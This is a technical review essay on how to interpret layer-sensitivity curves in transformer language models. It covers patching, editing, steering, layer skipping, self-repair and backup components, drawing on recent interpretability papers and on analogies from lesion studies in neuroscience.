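Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, interpret a step as the point where a model stops reading an instruction and starts carrying it out. They built three small tasks whose prompts contain everything needed for the answer. In Key–Value, the model returns the value of a requested field from a short record. In Quote Attribution, it names the person who wanted to go to a given place. In Letter Selection, it returns the first or last letter of a word. Each prompt is paired with another that differs only in the instruction's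 keyword, such as "glyph" instead of "fruit". This change alters the correct answer.

The experimenters copied the residual stream at the keyword from one twin into the other, layer by layer, in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The flip rate is the fraction of items for which the model then gives the other twin's answer. In all three models and all three tasks, it was high from the earliest layers up to some depth and then fell close to zero. The experimenters fitted each curve with two constant levels and a single break, and called the last layer before the break the onset. The depth of the onset varied between tasks and models.

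Pola and Balasubramanian also chained the tasks in pairs. In one chain, the model had to identify who wanted to go to the mall and then name that person's pet. The onset stayed at about the same layer as in the single tasks. They conclude that the task has been determined by that point, and that later layers carry it out without using the keyword again.

The data support the last part of this claim. After the onset, the answer no longer depends much on the keyword's position, because the information that later computation uses has already moved to other positions. But the data do not show that execution starts at that layer. The record comes before the keyword in the prompt, so the model could already use attention at the keyword to look up the requested value. In that case, the transfer would carry "orange" rather than "fruit", and the model would have finished most of the task before the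 supposed onset.

The experiment cannot distinguish these two accounts because both twins contain the same record, so patching in either "fruit" or "orange" produces the answer "orange". Twins with different records would distinguish the accounts. If the source record lists an orange and the target record a lemon, the answer "lemon" would show that the patch moved the instruction, and "orange" would show that it moved the result. The two-hop finding is ambiguous in the same way. An unchanged onset means that the keyword's information leaves at the same depth however much work the task involves, but the model could do the first hop before or after the information leaves.

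*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) shows how informative it can be to sort answers by what moved. Its experimenters patched a model that answers questions about images. Up to layer 15, patching the word for a shape moved the request, so the model answered the other prompt's question about its own image. At a later colon, patches at layers 23 to 29 moved what the paper calls a pointer, in 78.6% of cases at the best layer. From layer 30, patches there copied the other prompt's answer letter. A flip rate that counted only changed answers would have combined these three effects into one curve.

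Two details of the onset study also weaken its case. First, the experimenters patched tokens from the record as a control, and this never changed the answer. It could not have, because tokens in Llama attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. The record comes before the keyword, so its activations are the same in both twins at every layer. Patching the tokens after the keyword would have been a real test. Second, the fitting procedure always finds a break. A curve that falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 has no boundary, yet the best fit puts one in the middle and accounts for 75% of the variance. The single-task curves do seem to drop sharply, but the two-hop curves taper, and the procedure reports one onset layer for both.

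In the 8-billion-parameter model, the flip rate at the last token of the prompt did not rise until some layers after the onset. In the toy example, by contrast, the last token's curve rises exactly as the landmark's curve falls. The delay suggests that the information first moves to tokens in between, perhaps those of the closing "Final answer only: one word", so the transfer itself may take more than one step.

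### Whether a peak shows where to intervene

Most of the evidence suggests that the layers at a peak are not the best place to change a function, even though one might expect them to be if the peak marked the layers that carry it out. Hase and colleagues found that a fact's tracing curve hardly predicts where ROME can rewrite it. They considered whether they had chosen the wrong kind of edit, since causal tracing restores a fact rather than rewriting it. They therefore tried four other tasks: bringing back the answer the model gives when its input is noisy, erasing the right answer, strengthening it, and forcing the model to produce it despite a noisy subject. They combined these with four editing methods, some of which changed one layer and some five.

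The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in success on average. The tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points, when the edit had to overcome the same noise that tracing uses. One objection to the original finding is that ROME succeeds almost everywhere, which leaves little variation to predict. But the wider set of experiments had plenty of variation, and tracing still predicted very little of it. Restricting the analysis to facts with sharply concentrated tracing curves made almost no difference, which matters most here because those curves look most like a stage.

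In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) started instead with an edit that works. Earlier researchers had made Alpaca-7B more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because probes on them best distinguished true from false answers. Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared it with steering 16 random sets of 16 heads. Steering the chosen heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looks like good evidence that those heads handle truthfulness.

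But the same activations had been used to choose the heads and to derive the steering vectors, so the random heads may have done badly only because their vectors were poor. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The trained edits to the chosen heads did about as well as training the attention output weights throughout the model, and the trained edits to random heads often did too. When only one head was edited, five of 24 heads picked at random matched the full training, and probes did not do well on any of those five. If those 24 are typical, roughly 200 heads in the model would match it.

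Location still mattered somewhat, since 19 of the 24 single heads fell short. The chosen heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to rate given answers. But Wang and Veitch are right that successful steering at a location is very weak evidence that the behaviour normally originates there, because an optimiser can use almost any component that can influence the output. A peak in a steering curve is also very weak evidence of this, and weaker still if the experimenter computed each layer's vector with a rule of thumb that suits some layers better than others.

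In a third study, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) examined models that fill in masked words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. They traced facts at the last subject token, then edited 500 facts at a time in a window of four neighbouring layers, which they moved through the network. Across the windows, tracing effect matched edit success closely in LLaDA (rank correlation 0.98) but poorly in Dream (0.33).

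The low figure comes from the editing results, not from a noisy tracing curve. Two other ways of locating the facts in Dream, one based on gradients and one on switching off MLPs, each had a correlation of 0.98 with causal tracing, but edits continued to work well in layers where the tracing effect had already fallen. When editing succeeds nearly everywhere, a rank correlation also depends on small differences between windows that may be noise. The 0.98 needs some caution too, because neighbouring windows share three of their four layers. This overlap makes both curves smooth, and two smooth curves that rise and fall in similar places will correlate strongly. The 0.98 also does not contradict the result for GPT-J, because Park and Jo compared averages over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether an individual fact's curve predicts where to edit that fact.

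Other recent results are also mixed. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers with stronger tracing effects. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes attempts to correct AI agents' mistakes in five model families by retraining only a causally important band of layers. The researchers wrote down in advance a rule that used the depth of the causal peak to predict where this would succeed, but the rule failed on new families.

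### Changing a behaviour and producing it

None of this refutes the localizations themselves, because the best place to change a behaviour can differ from the place that normally produces it. In the first version of the toy example, only the MLP in layer 5 writes the city. An editor could still alter the MLP in layer 12 so that it cancels "Rome" and writes "Paris" whenever the landmark is the Colosseum, and attention would then copy the new city in layers 18 to 20. Editing any other MLP up to layer 17 would work equally well. Edit success would therefore be flat over 18 layers and uncorrelated with where the lookup happens, even though the claim that layer 5 does the lookup is correct.

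Hase and colleagues give much the same reply in defense of causal tracing. They suggest that information builds up over many layers and that an edit to one layer can override what the others have written. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They add that this would be surprising, since swapping a transformer's layers badly hurts its performance.

The reply is sound, but if failed edits do not count against a localization, then successful edits do not count for it, even though researchers have often presented them as confirmation. Claims that rest on other evidence keep that support. For example, the experiment that held MLP outputs fixed still supports the causal tracing result in GPT-2 XL. The claim that 16 heads are responsible for truthfulness in Alpaca loses much of its support, because the main evidence for it was that probes and steering worked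 well there.

Someone who only needs to change the model's answers can ignore the peak and edit whichever layer works best, as Park and Jo did. But monitoring truthfulness by watching a few heads requires those heads to be necessary for it, and edits at so many other heads also succeed, which is a reason to doubt that they are.

### Profiles that change from model to model

Even a peak that marks a function in one model may not be a guide to other models. In *Steering off Course*, Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods are meant to capture a task, such as giving antonyms or naming capitals, from prompts with worked examples and insert it into a prompt without them. One uses a function vector, the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the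 other uses a task vector, a copy of the whole residual stream from a single layer.

The best layer for inserting a task vector or function vector varied widely between models and tasks, and in some models insertion had no effect at any layer. Even at the best layer, task vectors reached 90% of the accuracy obtained with five worked examples in only 35% of model-task combinations. Function vectors did so in 20% with their usual settings and in 52% after an extensive search.

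Some of the variation in the best layer may be noise. The function-vector tests used 50 word pairs per task, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and on a flat curve the highest point could fall almost anywhere. Noise is a weaker explanation for task vectors, whose accuracy was often high at the best layer but low on average over all layers. Their curves therefore have narrow peaks, and the peaks are at different layers.

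The third method, DoLa, compares the model's final predictions with logit-lens predictions from an earlier layer, on the assumption that factual knowledge emerges gradually. On TruthfulQA it clearly helped Llama 7B and Pythia 6.9B, but it helped the other eight models little or not at all and made some of them worse. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the profiles. In the models they plotted, the right and wrong answers both stayed improbable until a late layer and then rose together, so the earlier layers provided little useful contrast.

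Models can also differ in which component produces the peak. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more than the MLPs to recalling facts at the last subject token, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-2 XL. Park and Jo's tracing curves partly support this. Early attention makes an extra contribution in Qwen2.5 and in Dream, which was initialized from Qwen2.5's weights, but the MLPs remain the main source in both. Further training can also move a model's peak. *Moir* (2026) found that Qwen3's tracing peak shifted from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

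### What a narrow peak licenses

Suppose a peak is only a few layers wide, appears when the experimenter intervenes on single layers, and recurs with new prompts of the same kind and with a second measure. It is then reasonable to conclude that, on such prompts, this model's answer depends much more on those layers than on their neighbours. This rules out a computation to which all layers contribute about equally. If the peak comes from blocking or patching attention between two positions, we can also conclude that information affecting the answer moves from one position to the other in those layers.

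The window in Laya comes close to this standard, though it is four layers wide by design. Khan and colleagues repeated the test on two kinds of question they had not used to choose which components to study, and blocking layers 14 to 17 cut the share of answers that followed the name from 75.0% to 19.4%. These were the best four layers to block in four of the five versions of the model tested, and in the fifth the best window was two layers later. They had predicted in writing that the model would read the names in the first third of its layers, so they were not finding what they expected. But all five versions descend from one released model, so their agreement is no evidence about other models.

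Even a peak this good doesn't show that the layers form a stage. No single attention head accounted for more than 8.8 points of the effect, and the ten most influential heads accounted for only 29% of the total, so the transfer is concentrated in a few layers but spread across many heads. The model evidently also uses the descriptions in these layers, because when the experimenters blocked attention from the markers to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, it followed misplaced names on 86.2% of questions instead of 66.9%. A curve that measured only the effect of the names would not have revealed this.

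## Broad plateaus, redundancy and compensation

Many layer-sensitivity curves have no peak and stay level across ten or twenty layers, near the top or bottom of the scale. What such a plateau means depends on the intervention, because some interventions test whether the model needs a layer and others test whether a change at that layer is enough to produce the effect. A high plateau therefore may not be one long stage, and a low one may not be a stretch of the network that does little.

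| Intervention | High plateau | Low plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a layer | The model needs every one of these layers | The model can do without any one of them |
| Patching the residual stream at one token | The token carries the relevant information at all these depths | The token does not carry it, or no later layer reads it there |
| Steering or editing | A change at any one of these layers is enough | A change at any single layer is too little |

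Patching produces many long plateaus simply because layers carry information forward. In the toy model with 32 layers, patching the landmark token had its full effect at every layer up to 17, even in the version where the MLP in layer 5 did all the computation and the layers after it only carried the city forward. A high plateau from skipping layers would be a stronger finding, because it would mean that none of those layers was spare, but skipping layers in the middle of a language model usually produces a low plateau.

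### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They skipped each layer in turn and, in a second experiment, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, so that layer 8, for example, ran before layer 7. The models typically kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions.

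The first layer was the main exception. Skipping or swapping it ruined the predictions of every model, which then spread their probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong token. Lad and colleagues infer that this layer is an extension of the embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors, and that the rest of the network cannot process the stream without it. Swapping the last layer with its neighbour did similar damage in some models but left GPT-2's predictions largely intact.

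Swapping two adjacent layers can show whether the second depends on the first, which skipping one layer at a time cannot. The two toy networks from the beginning had the same curve, although layer 3 used layer 2's output in only one of them. If layers 2 and 3 were swapped, that network would lose 3.0 points, because layer 3 would run before the landmark had been marked as Italian. The other network would lose nothing. In the real models, swapping two middle layers did less harm than skipping one. Most middle layers therefore do not depend heavily on their immediate predecessor, though they may still depend on layers further back. Because swapping neighbouring middle layers mostly does not do serious harm, this also weakens a remark by Hase and colleagues, who thought it would be surprising if many layers could store the same fact, given that swapping layers badly hurts a transformer.

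Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four stages. They looked for other signs of these stages in 16 models from five families.

| Proposed stage | Operation | Evidence besides skipping and swapping | Effect of skipping a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens | Very large at the first layer |
| Feature engineering | Builds up the meaning of words in context | Probes for word meaning do best | Small |
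| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common | Small |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common | Larger at the end |

The skipping curve supports at most the first and last stages of this scheme. The boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling falls somewhere in the middle of the plateau, and nothing in the curve marks it. If that boundary were sharp, swapping the layers on either side of it should do more harm than swapping two layers within a stage, but Lad and colleagues describe the whole middle as robust to swaps. Even the evidence for detokenization is limited, because the layer that is catastrophic to skip is the one they treat separately, as an extension of the embedding.

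The case for four stages therefore rests on the other signs, most of which change gradually. Attention becomes steadily less local with depth. Neurons that promote tokens start to appear around the midpoint and are densest at about 85% of the depth, before neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them. In one experiment that intervened on the later stages, Lad and colleagues ran a block of five layers twice, layer by layer, and found that repeating blocks in the second half of the network made its predictions more confident. This fits a late sharpening operation, but promoting the leading token a second time would also raise confidence, so the result doesn't separate the last two stages.

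Lad and colleagues describe the stage boundaries as approximate. They add that several stages may occur within one layer and that individual tokens may follow different paths from the average. With those qualifications, the scheme is a plausible account of how the mix of operations changes with depth, but it does not show that each block of layers carries out a single operation and passes on the result.

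### Why the middle can be flat

A sensitivity curve may be flat because many layers each make a small contribution. Suppose the right answer leads its only rival by 6.0 logits, and each of thirty layers adds 0.2 to that lead. Skipping any one layer leaves a lead of 5.8 and lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9975 to 0.9970. The top prediction never changes, so a curve showing how often it changes is zero at every layer, even though the thirty layers together supply the entire lead.

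Lad and colleagues also measured KL divergence, which compares the full probability distributions before and after an intervention. It detects changes that leave the top prediction the same, but it understates small changes relative to large ones. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change in logits, so a layer with a tenth of another's effect on the logits has about a hundredth of its KL divergence. Next to a spike at the first layer, middle layers with modest effects will appear to contribute almost nothing.

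Layers may also duplicate one another. Suppose layers A and B can each supply the city, and the model loses 3.0 points if neither does. The table compares this network with three others.

| Relation between the layers | Skip A | Skip B | Skip both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can do the job alone | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Neither does anything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each does half | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Each needs the other | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

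A single-layer curve cannot distinguish the first two networks, one of which depends completely on the pair. Skipping both layers does distinguish them. But a third layer that could perform the same operation would hide it again, because removing any two of the layers would leave one to perform it. A model with 26 layers has 325 pairs, 2,600 triples and 14,950 sets of four, so nobody can rule out redundancy in a large model by testing every set of layers.

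If A and B both write the city to the residual stream, skipping one halves the total. They are completely redundant, with no change in the score, only if a later layer responds to whether the city is present, regardless of the amount, or if B writes more when A is skipped.

Averaging over different prompts is a third source of plateaus, as in the six-layer network with six kinds of question. A larger version has thirty layers and ten equally common groups of prompts. Each group depends on its own three layers, and skipping any one of them changes every answer in the group. Skipping any layer therefore changes the answers for exactly one group, so the average effect is 0.1 at every layer, while the curve for a single prompt has three spikes of 1.0.

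The usual check, looking at the spread around the average, can't distinguish this network from a second one in which skipping a layer changes the answers to a random tenth of the prompts, with a different random tenth for each layer. The average at each layer is again 0.1, and the standard deviation across prompts is 0.3 in both networks. In both, two prompts chosen at random share an average of 0.3 sensitive layers out of thirty. The difference appears only after sorting the prompts into groups. Two prompts from the same group share all three sensitive layers in the first network, but still only 0.3 on average in the second. Someone who forms the groups by looking at the curves should check them on new prompts, since random scatter will always produce some apparent clusters.

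### Different tokens in one sentence

Averages over tokens also hide differences. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, switched off attention in the 24-layer Pythia-410M from a chosen layer to the end, at every token position except the last. For the prompt "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods", they recorded the next-token prediction at "recognition" and at "symbolic". They measured each prediction's entropy, which is higher when the model is less certain, and the margin between its two highest logits. The table shows how far each measure moved from its normal value.

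| Attention off from layer | Entropy, "recognition" | Entropy, "symbolic" | Margin, "recognition" | Margin, "symbolic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 3.84 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 2.84 | 1.85 | 0.51 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 0.53 | 2.37 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 18 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The entropy of the prediction at "recognition" stays within 1.0 of its normal value if attention runs up to layer 10, while at "symbolic" attention has to run up to layer 17. Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that predictions settle at different depths for different tokens. That is probably right, but the ordering depends on the measure. With attention off from layer 12, the prediction at "symbolic" changes more than the one at "recognition" by entropy, but less by margin. The margin can also hardly change when the prediction is completely different. In the first row, with no attention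 at all, the margin at "symbolic" moves by only 0.01 while the entropy rises from 4.66 to 8.50.

The overall decline is weak evidence about stages, because starting later removes fewer layers. If all 24 layers contributed equally, the damage would still shrink steadily as the starting point moved up. Two tokens from one sentence show that positions can differ, but not how often or by how much.

### Steering that works at many layers

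A flat steering curve doesn't establish that every layer gives access to the same mechanism. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) found at least one layer where the mechanism differed. They trained one steering vector at a time, each at a single layer, in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and Llama3.1-8B-It, a general one. The training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and left the models' original weights unchanged. Vectors at most layers improved the average score on six benchmarks, and many recovered a large part of the gain from retraining the whole model.

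Two neighbouring points on a plateau can have similar heights for different reasons. In Qwen, the steering vector at the last layer worked mainly by making the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the end of each prompt, with no steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The vector one layer earlier did better and worked differently, acting partly on the logits directly and partly through the MLP in the final layer, where it favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution".

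Sinii and colleagues go further and conclude that steering relies on different mechanisms at different layers, because an early vector, after passing through the network, is nearly at right angles to the vector they trained at a later layer. But the changes that the vectors finally produce in the stream are much alike for every layer except the last. Between any two of those other layers, the average changes had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, where 1 means the same direction, while the last layer's change had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the rest. The early and middle vectors may well act differently at first but produce much the same final change. This would plausibly explain the plateau, since training at almost any layer would then yield a vector that produces the same useful shift in the output.

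On this plateau, vectors at layers 23 and 24 performed worse than those at neighbouring layers. Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25, but someone looking only at the curve could have mistaken the dip for a gap between two stages.

Even when intervening at any single layer succeeds, intervening at several together can work better. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) steered three models towards 12 tasks, such as translation or naming capitals, by adjusting at most 64 neurons in the outputs of attention heads. With only a few neurons adjusted, spreading them over several layers worked clearly better than keeping them in one. The best strength for one neuron could also depend on the strength of another in a different layer. A curve made from separate single-layer interventions misses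 such combinations. As with any optimised edit, though, the result does not show how the model normally does the task.

### How later layers offset an ablation

Redundancy in a transformer often involves a change in what later layers contribute. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's output, passed through the unembedding, adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt.

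For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and also disrupts later layers that use it. After the ablation of an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its support for the answer, and late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. An invented example shows how these changes add up.

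| Contribution to the logit | Intact | After ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated attention layer | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| A later attention layer | 0.5 | 1.4 | +0.9 |
| Late MLPs | −2.0 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| Everything else | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 4.6 | −0.9 |

The two later changes restore 2.1 of the lost 3.0 points, or 70%, which is about what McGrath and colleagues found at the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. The layer's height on a sensitivity curve is therefore 0.9. If its neighbours contribute 0.9 each and nothing offsets their removal, compensation erases a real peak, and the curve is flat even though this layer contributes more than three times as much as each neighbour.

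Some researchers suspected that models learn such backups from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But the Chinchilla model has them too and was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause.

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced part of self-repair to the normalisation before the unembedding. Removing a component usually makes the residual stream shorter, and normalisation then scales up whatever remains. Suppose a component contributes 2 to a logit of 10 and its removal shortens the stream by 10%. The remaining 8 becomes 8 / 0.9, or 8.9, so the logit falls by 1.1 instead of 2, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda also found late neurons that normally counteract an earlier attention head, and do so less when it is removed. They concluded that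 self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Opposition that was already there

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later components always oppose the signal, in proportion to its strength. On this view, an ablation removes the signal they were opposing and does not trigger a separate emergency response.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether factual statements were true or false. They paired each statement with one that differed only in the claim, such as a different city. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the core's signal by a dose λ, which is 1 when the core has its normal activation, 0 at the midpoint between the paired statements, and −1 when it has the activation from the opposite statement.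 For each later component they measured the contribution E to the right verdict at each dose, and fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the component's contribution at the midpoint, and the slope γ measures how the component responds to the core. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

An ordinary ablation compares only two points, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on. The next table shows an invented counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −3, and a component that switches on abruptly at the midpoint.

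| Dose λ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | −2 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Abrupt backup | −2 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

They agree at doses of 1, 0 and −1, the three doses Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to. At the half doses, a line through those points would miss the abrupt backup by 1.5, a quarter of its range. When they tested the half doses on real components, their lines missed by a median of 9% of the range. This is good evidence against an abrupt switch in most cases, although the result is also consistent with a gentle curve.

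Of 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Slopes tended to be steeper for components whose weights aligned more closely with the core's output, which suggests that the opposition is built into the network rather than caused by the experiment. Renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked.

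The same approach shows how arbitrary an ablation can be. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false twin, so the midpoint is 5. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −5 on the true statement, far past the opposite verdict, and +5 on the false one, making the signal for "false" five times as strong as normal. Neither dose removes the neuron's signal, and a curve from zero ablation would average these two very different interventions together.

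It is too early to treat the linear law as a general theory of compensation. It covers one task at one token position and holds only for doses between −1 and 1, beyond which the response levels off. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is not evidence about components in general. They also intervened on one or two neurons, a far smaller disturbance than skipping a whole layer. The law also held in part of a known circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten attention heads they could test were counterweights and the other three did not follow it.

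If the account is broadly right, a low point on a curve can correctly measure a layer's net effect, because other components of the intact model cancel much of what the layer writes. But a small net effect does not imply that the layer does nothing.

### Looking for the backups

When the likely main components are known, researchers can look for their backups directly. The best-studied case is GPT-2 small completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Three attention heads do most of the copying, yet ablating all three reduces the right name's lead over the other, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight other heads compensate for the rest of the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that removing the three main heads together with these backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

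The method in that paper measures how much ablating a head changes the output, first in the intact model and then with the three main heads already removed. The head's score is the increase between the two measurements, so a head that always matters scores low, as does one that never matters. To test the scores, the experimenters ranked 141 heads and computed the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 by chance. Of the two rankings compared earlier, the one from single ablations had an AUC of 0.60 and the one from this increase had 0.94. Measuring only after the main heads were removed gave 0.76, so removing them and comparing the two conditions both improved the ranking.

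Because only eight of the 141 heads are correct, a ranking can have a high AUC and still contain mistakes near the top. Average precision, a stricter measure, was 0.56, which is far above chance but means the list contains false alarms. Two other tests strengthen the result. When the experimenters removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads and not to damage in general. When they removed the main heads but held the selected backups at their normal outputs, performance dropped sharply, so the change in those backups sustains the answer.

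*Conditional Co-Ablation* calls some of these backups dormant, whereas Ahmad and colleagues describe components that are active all along. These descriptions can be compatible. A counterweight with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes nothing at the normal dose of 1 and 2 at a dose of 0, when the signal is gone. It would look dormant in the intact model even though it was responding to the signal all along.

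The method requires the experimenter to specify the main components. This is a large limitation when the curve is flat, because no layer stands out, so there is no obvious set to remove first.

### From rat cortex to the two halves of the mouse brain

Psychologists met the same problem in the 1920s, when Karl Lashley removed pieces of cortex from rats and tested them in mazes. The rats made more errors the more cortex he removed, and the location of the removed tissue mattered much less. Lashley called this mass action and took it as evidence that learning a maze does not depend on any one place in the cortex.

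Neither a low plateau nor Lashley's evidence for mass action shows that all parts of a system contribute in the same way. Lashley did vary the size of the damage, which a single-layer curve does not. But rats can learn a maze by sight, touch and smell, and larger lesions are likely to damage more of these senses, so the same pattern could come from several localised functions that substitute for one another. Burnston's criticism of inferences from interaction to holism applies here too, because many parts can contribute in different ways.

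Hu and colleagues illustrate redundancy with a mouse experiment that varied both the location and the extent of the damage. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) silenced one half of the premotor cortex or both, and the planning activity failed to recover in time only when both halves were silenced. Had they silenced only one side at a time, they could have concluded that neither half mattered much.

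Silencing two parts together doesn't always show how they back each other up. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* (2017) reports that mice could still discriminate between cues when either of two areas was silenced during the waiting period, and that silencing both areas together generally had stronger effects than silencing one. The paper leaves open whether the two areas are redundant or other parts of the brain compensate.

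A joint effect also does not show that the silenced parts are the whole mechanism. *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* (2023) tested the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that exchanges signals with the premotor cortex. If several regions independently maintain a choice, the others should soon restore it after a brief disturbance to one. But disturbing the superior colliculus produced a lasting bias in the cortex. Activity that looks redundant between the two halves of the cortex can therefore still depend on a third region. Similarly, removing two layers of a transformer may destroy an operation that also needs a third.

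### What to remove together

Removing several layers at once is informative even when every single-layer effect is the same. In the network with ten groups of prompts, removing the three layers that serve one group changes 10% of the answers, but removing one layer from each of three groups changes 30%. In the rival network with random effects, removing any three layers changes 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If damage depends only on the number of layers removed, as Lashley thought it depended only on the amount of cortex removed in rats, that favours spread-out computation. If it depends strongly on which layers are removed together, the layers on the plateau divide the labour to some extent.

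If the plateau contains a stage, removing the whole block should destroy one operation, while removing the same number of layers elsewhere should not. Tasks that do not use the operation should survive reasonably well. These controls are essential because removing several layers at once can push the residual stream outside its usual range and impair performance on every task. Dependence between particular pairs of layers can then suggest where the block begins and ends.

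Without such tests, a low plateau from skipping layers supports only the claim that no single layer in that range is indispensable for the prompts and measure used. It is not evidence that the range is one long stage or that it contains no stages. A high plateau from patching or steering shows where information is available or where an experimenter can change the answer, but not how many layers normally help produce that answer.

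## Two-humped and crossing curves

At least four arrangements can produce a curve with two humps and a valley between them. Only one of them is the two-stage process that the shape suggests, in which two groups of layers carry out different operations.

| Cause | Example | Curve for a single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two operations at different depths | An early layer finds a landmark's country and a late one finds that country's capital | Two humps |
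| One result written early and read late | An early layer finds the city and a late attention sublayer copies it to the last token | Two humps |
| Fragile ends | The model cannot run properly without its first and last layers | Two humps, whatever the task |
| A mixture of inputs | Some prompts depend on an early layer and others on a late one | One hump |

Fragile ends are the easiest explanation to check, because they should produce the same two humps on unrelated tasks. They may explain the two humps in Mamba-790m's skipping curve.

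### Two kinds of prompt in one average

Suppose that in a 32-layer model, half of the prompts depend mainly on layer 8 and the other half on layer 22. Skipping the layer a prompt mainly depends on lowers its score by 4.0 points, skipping either neighbouring layer lowers it by 2.0, and skipping any other layer lowers it by 0.2.

| Prompts | Layer 8 | Layers 7 and 9 | Layer 15 | Layers 21 and 23 | Layer 22 |
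|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early half | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Late half | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Average | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The average curve has two clear humps, although no single prompt's curve does. A uniform model, in which every prompt loses 2.1 points at layer 8 and 2.1 at layer 22, would produce the same average. Plotting a few individual prompts distinguishes the two models. If single-prompt curves are too noisy, the experimenter can correlate the drop at layer 8 with the drop at layer 22 across prompts. In the mixture, this correlation is −1 before noise weakens it. In the uniform model, it is near zero, or positive if some prompts are easier to disrupt than others. Skipping both layers together doesn't distinguish them if the effects add, because the average loss is then 4.2 points in both models.

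Averaging can merge two wide humps into one. If each half's hump is a normal curve, the average has two peaks only when the halves peak more than two standard deviations apart. With peaks at layers 8 and 22, a standard deviation of 7 layers or more produces a single hump centred on layer 15, where no prompt peaks. Neuropsychologists know the same problem from averaging over patients. *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* gives it as a reason for studying single cases, since the mean of a mixed group may describe only some of its members, or none.

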